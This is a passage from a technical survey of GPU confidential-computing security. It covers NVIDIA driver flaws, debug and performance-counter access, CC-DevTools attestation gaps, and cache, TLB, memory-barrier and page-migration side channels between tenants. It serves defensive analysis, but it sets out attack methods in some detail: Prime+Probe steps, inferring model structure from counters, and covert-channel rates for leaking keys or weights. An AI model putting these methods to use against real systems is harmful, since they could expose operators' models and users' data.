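*GPUBreach* documents a driver flaw in detail. NVIDIA's driver sets aside part of the CPU's memory for messages from the GPU, and the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there so the two can communicate. Normally only the GPU's control processors write these messages, and the driver uses many of the values in them without checking them.

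One of these values gives the length of a message. The driver copies that many pieces into a buffer with room for 16. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can replace the message with a longer one, and the extra data overwrites pointers stored just after the buffer. The driver later uses these pointers to decide where to write. This let the researchers change four bytes at a kernel address of their choice, which was enough to give their program root access.

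The researchers found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. The attack worked on driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and doesn't depend on the GPU model. It also worked on a laptop GPU and an L4 server card when the researchers simulated the bit flip. Those tests confirm the driver flaw on both GPUs but don't show that Rowhammer works on them.

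Rowhammer gives the attacker control of the GPU, but reaching the host from there depends on an ordinary software bug. NVIDIA could fix that bug without new hardware by having its software copy each message to private memory and check the values before using them, as the researchers suggest. They reported the attack in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the CVM, and the host can alter some of the queue data the driver reads. If the driver doesn't check those values, the host might be able to attack the CVM without flipping any bits. Neither the GPUBreach team nor Gu and colleagues report testing this.

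### The NHN Cloud intrusion

In December 2026 the South Korean company NHN Cloud disclosed that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to break into its systems. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) summarises the company's notice of 6 December. The attackers got into containers in the Gwangju region and installed malware. The company also found signs that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. It recorded the first attempt on 29 November but had not established when the attackers got in.

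NHN Cloud did not name the flaws. NVIDIA had disclosed five serious driver bugs on 30 September, most of which could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges, but nobody has publicly connected them to the intrusion. If the attackers used one of these bugs, NHN Cloud had about two months to install the patch, but no patch would have been available for an unknown bug.

Reports also differ on whether the attackers took any data. In the headline of *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the company says the attackers stole none. According to ThreatRoundup, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any theft of personal data but was sending separate leak notices to affected customers. Neither account mentions model weights or GPU memory, though an attacker who controls a hypervisor could read both on an ordinary GPU.

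## Debug features and performance counters

Debug features, unlike driver bugs, give access on purpose, because programmers need to see inside a running chip to find errors and speed up their code. Whether these features leak confidential data depends on who can turn them on and whether the data's owner can tell that they are on.

### Four features and what they reveal

According to its manual, *CUDA-GDB* (2026), NVIDIA's GPU debugger lets a user stop a program at a chosen instruction (a breakpoint) and run it one step at a time (single-stepping). The user can also read and change the memory and variables of any thread running on the GPU. Someone who attached this debugger to a model server could read weights and prompts directly.

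A memory dump copies a program's memory, including its data, to a file. A crash dump does this when the program fails, and CUDA-GDB can also create a dump on demand. Dumps can outlast the program. Resetting a GPU erases its memory but not a dump saved to disk.

A hardware debug access level is a setting that controls how much of the chip a debugging interface, such as the JTAG test connection, can reach. A level that is too permissive might let an attacker read registers or memory without going through the driver, although the setting itself reveals nothing.

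Performance counters reveal activity, such as how many bytes the chip read or how many multiplications it did, but not the values it processed. Tracing tools also show activity, recording when each kernel or copy starts and ends. Hunt and colleagues used this kind of information in Telekine to guess the subjects of photographs.

### How a total can reveal a model's structure

Suppose one layer of a language model has a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers, which takes up about 33.6 million bytes. The GPU normally has to read the whole matrix from memory to produce a token, so a counter of bytes read rises by about that amount. If the next layer's matrix is 4,096 by 16,384, the counter rises by about another 134 million. An attacker who reads the counter often enough can work out the size and order of the layers.

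The counter rises by the same amount whatever values the weights have, so it doesn't help the attacker copy them. But it can reveal something about the length of a user's conversation. The KV cache grows with the conversation, and the GPU rereads it for each new token, so the number of bytes read per token rises too.

Real measurements are less clean because caches absorb some reads and a busy server handles many users at once. Even Banerjee and colleagues, who added their own byte counter to an NPU, missed some boundaries between layers.

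### The first attacks and NVIDIA's response

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rendered Insecure* that ordinary programs could use counters to spy on each other on NVIDIA GPUs. In one attack, a spy program running on the same GPU as a web browser tracked the browser's use of GPU memory, or read performance counters, while the browser drew a page. A classifier used these patterns to identify which of 200 popular websites the user had opened, with roughly 90% accuracy. The researchers also inferred the timing of keystrokes in a password box.

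Their other spy program shared a GPU with a neural network and read performance counters while the network ran. It used them to estimate the number of neurons in the input layer, which is only one of many details in a modern model's architecture.

*Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) went further, showing that an attacker could infer the types and order of a model's layers, and some of their settings, while sharing a GPU with it during training. The attacker's program and the victim's took turns on the GPU. Each time the victim ran, its data pushed some of the attacker's data out of the caches, and the attacker's own counters recorded the reloads. A second model, trained on these readings, inferred the layer details. Neither attack extracted weights.

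In early 2019, NVIDIA acknowledged the counters as a vulnerability, CVE-2018-6260, and changed its drivers so that only administrators could read them by default. This restriction still exists. For example, someone profiling a program in Windows' built-in Linux environment must enable access to the counters in the Windows host's control panel, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Nsight Compute 2026.4, a tool that measures individual kernels.

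This change stops a co-tenant with an ordinary account on a shared machine from reading the counters. It doesn't protect against a hostile host, because the host's administrator already has permission to read the counters, can give that permission to others, and controls the driver that enforces the restriction.

### Counters that include other people's work

Some counters cover a whole GPU instead of one program. When several programs share a GPU, Nsight Compute can't exclude the other programs' traffic from its measurements of memory and the shared L2 cache. NVIDIA presents this as an accuracy problem and suggests profiling on an otherwise idle GPU, but a spy could use these measurements to learn about the other programs' activity.

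According to the same notes, MIG prevents programs in other compute instances from affecting the results, but programs in the same instance do affect them.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU), which lets several virtual machines use one GPU, offers less separation. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Nsight Systems, a tool that draws timelines of a program's activity, warn that device-level metrics cover all the work on the GPU. Some of that work may belong to another virtual machine. vGPU 13.0 made these metrics available to users.

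A customer may not be able to turn on profiling alone. According to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations*, the operator has to enable it for each virtual machine through a hypervisor setting. A cloud provider could therefore refuse profiling to customers who share a GPU with others. A provider that allows it, perhaps so a customer can tune a model, may also let that customer watch the activity of other customers on the same GPU. The provider would have introduced that flaw, since the software is behaving as NVIDIA documents it.

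Since CUDA 13.1, CUPTI, the library that profiling tools rely on, can report whether a metric covers one program's context or the whole device, which helps tool makers label their results. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI say that its list of available counters leaves out the device-level ones by default. A tool can still include them by setting a single parameter.

### CC-On and CC-DevTools

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have three settings. CC-Off is normal operation, CC-On is the full confidential mode, and CC-DevTools is a version for developers.

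In CC-On, the GPU disables the performance counters for everyone, including administrators and the customer whose model is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that someone could use the counters to infer what the device is doing. The GPU also restricts what it shares with the baseboard management controller, which on an ordinary server can report the GPU's performance counters along with its temperature and inventory. In confidential mode, the controller gets only anonymous information about the card's health.

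CC-DevTools makes the counters available again. Developers need it because profiling in CC-Off would not show some delays that occur only in confidential mode, such as the wait for encrypted copies through bounce buffers.

NVIDIA has described CC-DevTools in conflicting ways. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in their white paper that all the encryption and bounce buffers stay on and only access to the counters changes. NVIDIA's launch description of the H100 calls CC-DevTools a partial mode that matches the workflow of CC-On "with security protections disabled". The white paper is probably the better guide because it is newer and more specific, but neither document lists which firewalls remain active, so customers should treat CC-DevTools as unprotected.

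### A verifier that ignores the mode

Suppose a company rents a confidential GPU to run a secret model. The company runs a service that checks the GPU's attestation report and then sends the CVM a key to decrypt the weights. The host's administrator wants to observe the model, so they set the GPU to CC-DevTools mode and reset it. They can do this with a command over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller.

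The GPU is still genuine, with valid certificates and firmware that NVIDIA signed. If the company's service checks only these facts, it sends the key. The CVM then decrypts the weights and loads them onto a GPU with open counters. The model gives correct answers, so nobody has an obvious reason to suspect a problem.

How much the administrator learns is less clear. NVIDIA's profiling tools run inside the CVM, where the host shouldn't be able to start them, so the host would need to read the counters from outside, perhaps through the control registers. Gu and colleagues scanned those registers with confidential mode off and on, but don't report scanning them in CC-DevTools mode. If the host can reach the counters, it could probably learn the model's architecture and how heavily people use it. It could learn more if CC-DevTools also turns off other protections.

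An attacker who has already broken into the CVM gains less from the change, because they can copy the weights there without a debugger.

NVIDIA's standard verifier should catch the switch. NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that GPUs in CC-DevTools mode are clearly identifiable and fail attestation. The danger therefore lies in software that checks only part of the attestation report, treats a failure as a warning, or, like Meta's WhatsApp service before its audit, never requests a report.

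In CC-On, the driver refuses all work until someone sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, which normally happens after attestation. In CC-DevTools, the bit is already set, so a program that took it as evidence of successful attestation would accept a GPU that had never passed. NVIDIA (2024) listed this as a known issue in February 2024, and the August 2025 notes still include it.

The bit is weak evidence in CC-On too, because a user can set it by hand. Google Cloud tells customers to confirm that the GPU reports "CC status: ON" and then run a command that sets the bit to ready after each reboot. The command doesn't check a signature, so customers have to run attestation as a separate step.

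An operator could also choose the wrong mode by accident. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user pointed out that the example in the company's deployment guide set the mode to devtools. The reply was that CC-On was available and that devtools would open the counters. An engineer who copied the example would have had a GPU that worked normally and seemed confidential, but with its counters open. A strict verifier protects against both this mistake and a dishonest host.

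### Which tools work in each mode

All of NVIDIA's usual tools can work in CC-Off, subject to the permissions on the machine. Support in the other modes has changed over time, and the documents don't fully agree:

| Tool | CC-DevTools | CC-On |
|---|---|---|
| Nsight Systems (timelines) | Traces CUDA programs, but can crash and lose data | Blocked |
| Nsight Compute (counters for each kernel) | Not supported | Not supported |
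| CUDA-GDB (breakpoints and memory inspection) | Supported since CUDA 12.2, according to its manual | Manual announces support only for CC-DevTools |
| CUPTI and GPU crash dumps | On the supported list in 2024, mode not stated | On the supported list in 2024, mode not stated |

The CC-On entry in the first row comes from an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), which states that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems. NVIDIA does not support any profiling tools in Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode for Hopper servers.

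The entry for Nsight Compute is surprising, since NVIDIA created CC-DevTools to make counters available. Yet the 2026.4 notes rule out profiling in "any Confidential Computing mode". This limits developers who use that tool, but it isn't a security barrier, because the hardware still leaves the counters open in CC-DevTools and someone could write another program to read them.

The sources also conflict on debugging. NVIDIA wrote in its February 2024 release notes that developer tools supported only profiling and that CUDA-GDB did not work. But according to the debugger's manual, it has supported CC-DevTools since CUDA 12.2, released in 2023. The manual is newer than the release notes, so the debugger probably works now, and anyone deciding whether to trust a GPU in CC-DevTools should assume that it does.

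The 2024 notes don't distinguish CC-DevTools from CC-On, so it is unclear whether a confidential GPU can produce a crash dump in CC-On. If it can, the dump would presumably go to the CVM, which could store it safely. But if the CVM wrote the dump to an unencrypted disk, the host could read it. Operators can prevent this by turning dumps off or encrypting the disk.

When tracing in CC-DevTools, Nsight Systems may crash as a program exits if the program uses libcrypto, part of OpenSSL, losing any data it has not yet saved. Developers can avoid the loss by ending the trace or forcing the tool to save its data before the program exits.

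Newer GPUs can also record the start and end of each kernel in hardware, which is more accurate than the older software method and slows the program less. When NVIDIA introduced this feature with CUDA 12.8, it did not support it on confidential systems. The current notes exclude only "some" confidential configurations, without naming them. Where the feature doesn't work, Nsight Systems may switch to the software method.

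### Tuning a model without exposing it

Disabling the counters makes a slow program harder to fix, and confidential mode adds delays for developers to investigate. NVIDIA's operations guide says that even the standard CUDA function for measuring the time between two GPU events is inaccurate in confidential modes, and advises against using it.

Replacing an encryption key can also cause unexplained pauses. During the replacement, all traffic that uses the key stops, and the affected channels accept no new work. An application can't detect this directly, but since CUDA 12.9, CUPTI has recorded the time of each stage of the replacement, so developers can tell a key change from a fault in their own code.

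Developers can do much of the tuning without secret data. They can build a copy of the model with random weights, send it made-up prompts, and profile it in CC-DevTools. The copy has layers of the same size and moves the same amount of data, so most delays should be similar. When the tuning is finished, the operator switches to CC-On, which requires a reset. The real model is loaded only after that reset.

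The copy still has the real model's architecture, so a developer who wants to keep the architecture secret should not profile the copy on a machine they don't trust. Random weights can also change a model's behaviour. Some models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and random weights would send the tokens to different parts. Made-up prompts may also differ from real requests in length and timing.

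Problems that appear only with real users are the hardest to solve. The operator can't enable the counters on a running CC-On system, and switching modes would put users' data on a GPU that fails attestation. They can still measure response times on the CPU inside the CVM, but those times don't show which part of the GPU caused a delay. A company that serves sensitive data can reasonably accept this loss of detail, because enabling the counters in production would remove a protection from every user to diagnose a problem that a test system might reproduce.

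### Two unsafe debug access levels

In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in HGX and DGX, its platforms for servers with several GPUs. Both were misconfigurations that could let an attacker set an "unsafe debug access level". One (CVE-2025-23301) was in the GPU's VBIOS firmware, and the other (CVE-2025-23302) was in the LS10, a switch chip that connects the GPUs.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the VBIOS flaw as medium severity, with a base score of 4.2 out of 10. The only consequence it lists is denial of service, meaning that an attacker could stop the system from working. *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, lists the same consequence for the switch flaw. Neither description mentions a loss of confidentiality.

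NVIDIA did not list disclosure as a consequence of either flaw. This is some evidence that it found no way to read data through them, because the company knows what each debug level allows and would normally have listed disclosure if it had found a way. Confidential mode also does not promise to prevent crashes, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service.

The severity score gives the vendor's assessment without the reasoning behind it. The public descriptions don't define the debug levels or list the parts of the chip that each one opens. They also don't specify whether the attacker could change the level in CC-On mode or only on an ordinary GPU. NIST had not published its own score, so its entry provides no independent check.

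NIST's entry files the switch flaw under CWE-1244, a standard category for chips that expose an internal asset to an unsafe debug level. That is a reason for some caution, because flaws in this category can let an attacker read or change memory, depending on which asset is exposed. The asset exposed by the switch flaw hasn't been made public.

Attestation might not reveal such a misconfiguration either. If NVIDIA fixed the VBIOS flaw with a new firmware version, a customer could require that version before releasing any secrets. But if the fault were in a setting outside the firmware image, the attestation report would show it only if the GPU measures the register that holds the setting. NVIDIA's public descriptions of the flaws don't identify the setting.

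### Debug calls on Android phones

On phones, the likely attacker is a malicious app, and the operating system can block it from using debug features. In December 2025, Google described how it and the chip designer Arm had restricted access to Arm's Mali GPUs, which are in about 45% of Android devices.

Apps communicate with the GPU's driver through requests called IOCTLs. Google and Arm sorted Mali's IOCTLs into groups with different rules. Ordinary apps can still use the requests they need to run. Instrumentation requests, which profiling tools use to monitor GPU performance, are available only to Android's command-line shell and to apps that their developers have marked as debuggable. On production devices, the policy blocks debug requests and obsolete ones.

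Google's main concern was driver bugs. Since 2021, most exploits of Android kernel drivers have targeted the GPU, often by sending the driver malicious input. If the system blocks a request, apps can't use it to exploit driver bugs, including undiscovered ones. The same rule stops ordinary apps from reading performance measurements, which also reduces the risk of side channels.

Developers can still use their tools on their own test apps by marking those apps as debuggable. Google introduced the policy in stages to avoid breaking apps that relied on the restricted requests. Other manufacturers can adopt it, but each has to list the requests that its own GPU driver uses, and a mistake in that list could leave a debug request open. To make this easier, Arm now publishes its official categories for these requests with the Mali driver.

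The policy is closer to NVIDIA's administrator rule than to CC-On. Android's kernel enforces it, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can remove it. It protects the phone's owner from apps, but it can't protect a company's model from someone with full control of the phone.

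## Side channels between programs that share a chip

A program needs no special permission to time its own work, even if it isn't allowed to read performance counters. If another program is using the same part of the chip, the first program's work slows down, an effect known as contention. An attacker who measures the slowdown can learn when the other program is active and sometimes which parts of memory it uses.

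### How contention reveals activity

Programs can compete for several parts of a machine. A cache keeps copies of recently used data, and a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) keeps recently used page-table entries so the GPU doesn't have to search the tables for every access. Both have limited room, so a victim's entries push out the attacker's. Interconnects and memory controllers handle a limited number of requests at a time, so a busy victim makes the attacker's requests wait.

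The best-known attack on a cache is Prime+Probe. A cache consists of many small sets, and data from a given address can go in only one of them. Each set in an H100's L2 cache has room for 16 entries. Suppose that a read takes 300 clock cycles if the data is in the cache and 700 if it has to come from memory (these timings are illustrative). One round works like this:

1. The attacker reads 16 of their own addresses that belong to the same set, which fills it.
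2. They wait while the victim runs.
3. They read the 16 addresses again and time the reads.

If the victim did not use the set, all 16 reads come from the cache and take 16 × 300 = 4,800 cycles. If the victim read one address that belongs to the set, the cache removed one of the attacker's entries to make room, and the reads take 15 × 300 + 700 = 5,200 cycles.

The attacker can infer from the extra 400 cycles that the victim used the set, but not which address it read or what was stored there. To learn more, the attacker repeats the round on many sets over time, then compares the resulting pattern with those recorded from known programs on similar hardware.

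Prime+Probe is harder on a GPU than on a CPU. By default, programs take turns on a GPU, and a typical program touches nearly every cache set during its turn, so knowing that the victim used a particular set reveals little.

### What MIG separates

NVIDIA introduced Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) with the A100 in 2020. MIG divides a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own compute units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers, memory channels and ports on the chip's internal network. Prime+Probe on the L2 cache fails between instances because the attacker's data and the victim's never share a cache set.

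NVIDIA's other ways of sharing a GPU keep customers less separate. With vGPU, each virtual machine has its own memory but takes turns on the same compute units. The Multi-Process Service runs everyone's programs together without separate address spaces, so *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) advises against using it for customers who don't trust each other.

Zhang and colleagues were the first to break MIG's isolation with an attack of this kind. NVIDIA had described how MIG partitions the caches and memory controllers in detail, but not how it partitions the TLBs. To learn how the TLBs worked, the researchers changed page-table entries in GPU memory and checked whether the GPU used the new entries or old copies. They found that each instance had its own upper-level TLBs, but all instances shared the last-level TLB.

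Ordinary programs rarely need the last-level TLB because the upper levels cover so much memory, but an attacker can use it by reading from a very large number of pages. In a test on a commercial cloud, one instance sent data to another at up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. The channel still carried more than 25,000 bits per second while the customers were training neural networks. In a preliminary test without a cooperating sender, the attack also revealed, with no errors, which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was running.

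The researchers reported the TLB leak to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had sent them no update by the time they published. The company has since said that Hopper GPUs mitigate the leak.

*Invalidate+Compare* (2024) showed that an attacker on Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs could spy on a victim's use of the cache without a timer, by using a cache maintenance instruction and comparing stored values. The attack needs a shared L2 cache, so MIG blocks it. Customers who share a GPU through vGPU have less protection. Jin, Guo and Zhang adapted Prime+Probe to the TLBs of virtualised GPUs and used it to spy on one virtual machine from another.

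### A leak through memory barriers

MIG's cache partitions can leak information even though neither customer can push out the other's data. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026; not the IBM group that studied confidential mode) reports such a leak on the H100 and H200. It comes from memory barriers, instructions that make a program finish its earlier memory operations before starting new ones. A barrier in one instance also causes activity in the other instances' L2 partitions, which slightly delays certain reads there.

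On Hopper GPUs, launching a kernel triggers these barriers. A language model launches kernels constantly, about 19,000 for one response from the small model GPT-Neo 1.3B, which produces a steady signal. The attacker runs thousands of threads that read from their own part of the cache. When the victim launches kernels, these reads take about 0.7% longer, or roughly 11 cycles in 1,570.

*Behind Bars* used three-second recordings to identify, with 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models the victim was running. It also inferred the exact number of tokens in GPT-Neo's answers, which ranged from 30 to 100 tokens, 97.4% of the time. The second result assumes that the model handles one request at a time. When the model handles several at once, the attacker can see when each answer ends but can't tell which prompt it belongs to. The paper argues that MIG customers often do run one request at a time,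 because operators with heavier traffic need whole GPUs.

The older A100 and A30 leak less this way. A barrier in one instance still affects other instances, but kernel launches don't trigger barriers, so the attacks on language models fail on these chips.

The researchers told NVIDIA about the leak in June 2025, and the company asked them to wait three months before publishing. The leak was the same with every driver they tested, the newest of which was released in July 2025.

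### Page migration on the GH200

A program running on the GH200's GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but this is slower than reading the GPU's own memory. To speed up access, the GPU counts its reads of each 2 MB region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU alerts the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the program last read into GPU memory. The program can tell that the page has moved because reading it becomes faster.

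In PAGE404, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that this system leaks through the counters and through the driver. Both leaks work between MIG instances.

The GPU has only 256 of these counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, and MIG does not divide them among instances. When a set is full, a new region takes over an old region's counter, and the old count is lost. A spy can exploit this with a form of Prime+Probe that uses counters instead of cache entries. It reads a page 254 times, waits, and then reads it twice more. The page moves if its count survived, so a page that stays in place reveals that another program has taken over the counter.

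Two cooperating programs used the counters to send 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when they used two sets at once. A spy program could also identify, with about 94% accuracy, which of ten GPU programs a victim was running, without the victim's cooperation. But the researchers had changed those ten programs to keep their data in CPU memory, and a model whose weights and KV cache fit in GPU memory would hardly use the counters.

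The driver leaks information because it handles all customers' requests in a shared queue. When the victim launches a kernel or allocates memory, the driver takes longer to move the spy's page. The spy measures this delay by counting how many more reads it can make before the page moves, normally 20 to 30.

A sender can transmit data by slowing the driver. This channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate. Only about half of the attempts succeeded, because the sender can't fully control how busy the driver is.

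A spy can also use the delays to recognise what an unsuspecting victim is running:

| Victim's workload | Number of possibilities | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sample programs | 25 | about 94% | 4% |
| Language models | 20 | about 94% | 5% |
| CPU benchmark programs | 25 | about 89% | 4% |

The language models were small, with at most about three billion parameters. When the researchers trained their classifier on one cloud provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. That version relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so an attacker who began monitoring after the server had started would miss it.

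The CPU result is surprising because those victims didn't use the GPU. The paper attributes the delay to a lock that Linux uses when a program changes its memory map. But each process has its own lock, so this doesn't fully explain how one customer's program could delay another's.

The estimate of text length, which was off by an average of 4.6 tokens, came from running 20 prompts one at a time on Gemma 3 1B. The spy looked for signals from the victim's program starting and shutting down, then converted the time between them into a token count. A commercial server keeps running between requests, so it might not produce such clear signals.

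The test model was also slow, taking about 39 seconds to write 128 tokens, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.5 seconds. If the timing error stayed the same on a server that took 30 milliseconds per token, the estimate would be off by about 50 tokens.

Besides its argument about NVLink, NVIDIA said the leak was too coarse-grained to treat as a security issue. That description fits the experiments, which recovered no weights or text, but a customer may still want to hide which model they run or how long its answers are.

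The leak might also become more precise. If the spy's page and the victim's page are in the same 2 MB region, they share a counter. The researchers propose that a spy could bring the count close to 256, let the victim run, and then count how many more reads it takes to move the page. They estimate that this would reveal the victim's number of reads to within 5%, but present it as future work.

NVIDIA would have to give each MIG instance its own counters to close the counter leak. The driver leak might shrink if each customer had a separate driver, which vGPU provides, but NVIDIA doesn't support vGPU on Arm-based systems like the GH200. Even separate drivers may not be enough. MIGraine, a study cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, found leaks between MIG instances through page faults even when each instance was a separate vGPU.

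### Separate GPUs in one server

Customers with separate GPUs don't compete for resources inside a chip, but their GPUs may still share the server's main memory. Song and colleagues used this shared memory to estimate, from a neighbouring GPU, the length of a language model's answers. Their attacker repeatedly reads their own buffer in main memory and times the reads.

When the victim's GPU writes to CPU memory, the IOMMU translates each address. It keeps recent translations in a small cache and looks up the rest in tables in main memory. A victim that writes to many different pages causes many lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller. With the victim's traffic fixed at 4 GB/s, writes spread over a large area delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small area caused no clear delay.

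The researchers tested this explanation by turning the IOMMU off, which made the signal disappear, and then on again, which brought it back. Leaving the IOMMU off is a poor fix, because the IOMMU blocks some Rowhammer attacks.

Many large servers have two CPUs, each with its own memory controller. When both customers' buffers were on the same controller, the victim's activity added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845. With the buffers on different controllers, the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds. A provider could therefore nearly eliminate the leak by giving customers who don't trust each other separate controllers.

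The attacker could sometimes tell whether a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. With the smallest model, the attack was right 95.5% of the time, averaged over refusals and answers, compared with 50% for guessing. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 65% and 82% in two trials and failed in a third. It did not work on Mistral 7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

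These attacks work only if the victim keeps writing to CPU memory. In the researchers' synthetic test, those writes had to average at least about 2 GB/s. The server's memory also has to be busy already. An attacker can create that load, but the provider might notice.

GPUs connected by NVLink also share that link. *NVBleed* (2025) sent 70,590 bits per second between GPUs by creating contention on the link, with a 4.78% error rate. It used servers with the older P100 and V100 GPUs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that the GH200's much faster link would be harder to saturate.

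### How much data these channels can carry

Errors reduce the amount of useful data a channel can carry, because the sender has to add extra bits so that the receiver can correct them. A simple model is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit has the same probability *e* of arriving flipped. If the sender transmits *R* bits per second, the maximum rate of error-free data, or capacity, is

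C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

The driver channel in PAGE404 has *R* = 8,100 and *e* = 0.04. H(0.04) is about 0.242, so the capacity is 8,100 × 0.758, or about 6,100 bits per second.

At that rate, sending one megabyte (8 million bits) takes about 22 minutes. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights is 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, and would take nearly six years to send.

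The same calculation gives these times for the other channels:

| Channel | Capacity (bits per second) | 256-bit key | 1 MB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, *NVBleed* | 51,000 | 0.005 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 8 months |
| Shared TLB, Zhang and colleagues | 30,400 | 0.008 seconds | 4.4 minutes | 1.2 years |
| GH200 counters (two sets), Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 11,100 | 0.02 seconds | 12 minutes | 3.2 years |
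| GH200 driver, Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 6,100 | 0.04 seconds | 22 minutes | 5.8 years |
| Memory barriers, *Behind Bars* | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 85 minutes | 23 years |
| Shared host memory, Song and colleagues | 20 | 13 seconds | 4.6 days | 1,800 years |

The real times would probably be longer. The PAGE404 error rates include missing and extra bits, which are harder to correct than flipped bits, and the driver channel fails about half the time. But an attacker could send a compressed copy of the model, which would take the driver channel about a year and a half at four bits per weight.

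Small secrets are a more realistic target. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights from a disk needs only the key, which most of these channels could carry in a fraction of a second.

All of these figures assume a cooperating sender, a program on the victim's side that can already read the secret, such as a tampered software library. That program would normally send the data over the network, which is much faster, so a covert channel is useful mainly when the operator blocks or inspects outgoing traffic.

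Without a sender, the attacker learns only what the victim's activity happens to reveal. Two models with the same architecture but different weights would look almost the same to the attacker, as with performance counters.

Activity reveals more when a program's secret data determines what it does next. *Behind Bars* showed that an attacker could tell which of several graphs a victim was processing, because different graphs led to different sequences of kernel launches. Some models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, and an attacker who learned which ones might learn something about the text. *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could infer this routing from delays caused by an accelerator's power-saving circuits, rather than from contention.

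### Does exclusive use of a GPU solve the problem?

Most of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the victim's GPU. In confidential mode, one confidential virtual machine (CVM) normally has the whole GPU, so Gu and colleagues at IBM conclude that such attacks become critical mainly after an attacker has broken into the CVM.

Drean (2025), a co-founder of the confidential AI inference company Tinfoil, makes a similar argument for the company in *What About Side-Channels?* Tinfoil uses dedicated machines and doesn't let customers run their own code on them, so an attacker would have to compromise the company first. Drean also argues that an attacker would need thousands of samples to learn anything useful from a request, and that limits on the number of requests can prevent this. The argument about samples is weaker than the one about dedicated machines, because TDXRay reconstructed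 prompts on Intel CPUs from a single recording of each.

An attacker who controls the whole CVM has little need for side channels. They matter more if the attacker controls only one program inside the CVM. For example, a compromised image-processing tool might be able to run code on the GPU but not read the model server's memory. The tool could then monitor the model's activity through contention for shared GPU resources.

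Also, a customer with a whole GPU may still share the server with other customers. The attacker in Song and colleagues' study never used the victim's GPU. Bounce buffers may block this attack in confidential mode, but trusted I/O would remove those buffers. A hostile host can time the encrypted traffic directly, without a co-tenant.

The argument would fail if providers could divide a confidential GPU among several customers. NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent on whether they can. Its product page for MIG advertises up to seven instances on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, each isolated with confidential computing. But its 2025 release notes list only configurations that give a customer one or more whole GPUs. The *Platform Support* page for an early version of NVIDIA's confidential containers also allows only a whole GPU and rules out vGPU. A later release added support for assigning several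 GPUs to one customer, but not for sharing a GPU between customers.

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that the company's first white paper showed "multiple tenants per GPU" and that a newer one seemed to have dropped it. *Behind Bars* reports that combining MIG with confidential mode was an official configuration, but that NVIDIA had not released a driver for it when the paper was written.

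If NVIDIA does release one, the memory-barrier attack will be an obvious thing to test on it. Confidential mode disables performance counters, but this attack needs only a clock and permission to run ordinary programs. NVIDIA's documents describe cache side channels as mitigated in confidential mode because MIG partitions the cache, but the *Behind Bars* results on ordinary MIG instances cast doubt on that.

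### NPUs and other accelerators

All the contention attacks described above targeted NVIDIA GPUs, but the conditions they exploit are not specific to NVIDIA. Any accelerator that runs two customers' programs at once has to divide its memory, internal network and control software between them, and might leave some part shared. AMD's MI300X has a partitioning feature similar to MIG. *Behind Bars* did not test it because no AMD GPU was available, but reported its findings to AMD.

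An attack like the one Song and colleagues describe could also involve an NPU that uses the computer's main memory. They found that a busy CPU program could slow the attacker's GPU reads, and that a GPU could slow a CPU's reads. They predict that any device with DMA access to the same memory controller could cause or observe the delays, but they tested only CPUs and GPUs. This could matter on phones and laptops, where NPUs often share memory with the CPU and GPU.

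### Defences

Exclusive allocation is the simplest defence. Giving each customer a whole GPU blocks the TLB, memory-barrier and page-migration attacks, and giving each customer a whole server also blocks attacks through shared memory. However, a small model may use only a fraction of an H100, and the customer would have to pay for the rest.

Partitioning wastes less but works only if the designers find every shared part. MIG divides the caches and memory, but researchers still found leaks through the TLB, memory barriers, migration counters and the driver. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) found another leak in how the GPU changes its memory speed. All instances also share the PCIe connection to the CPU. An attacker can detect heavy traffic on it, such as during training or when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, but a model that does fit produces little traffic.

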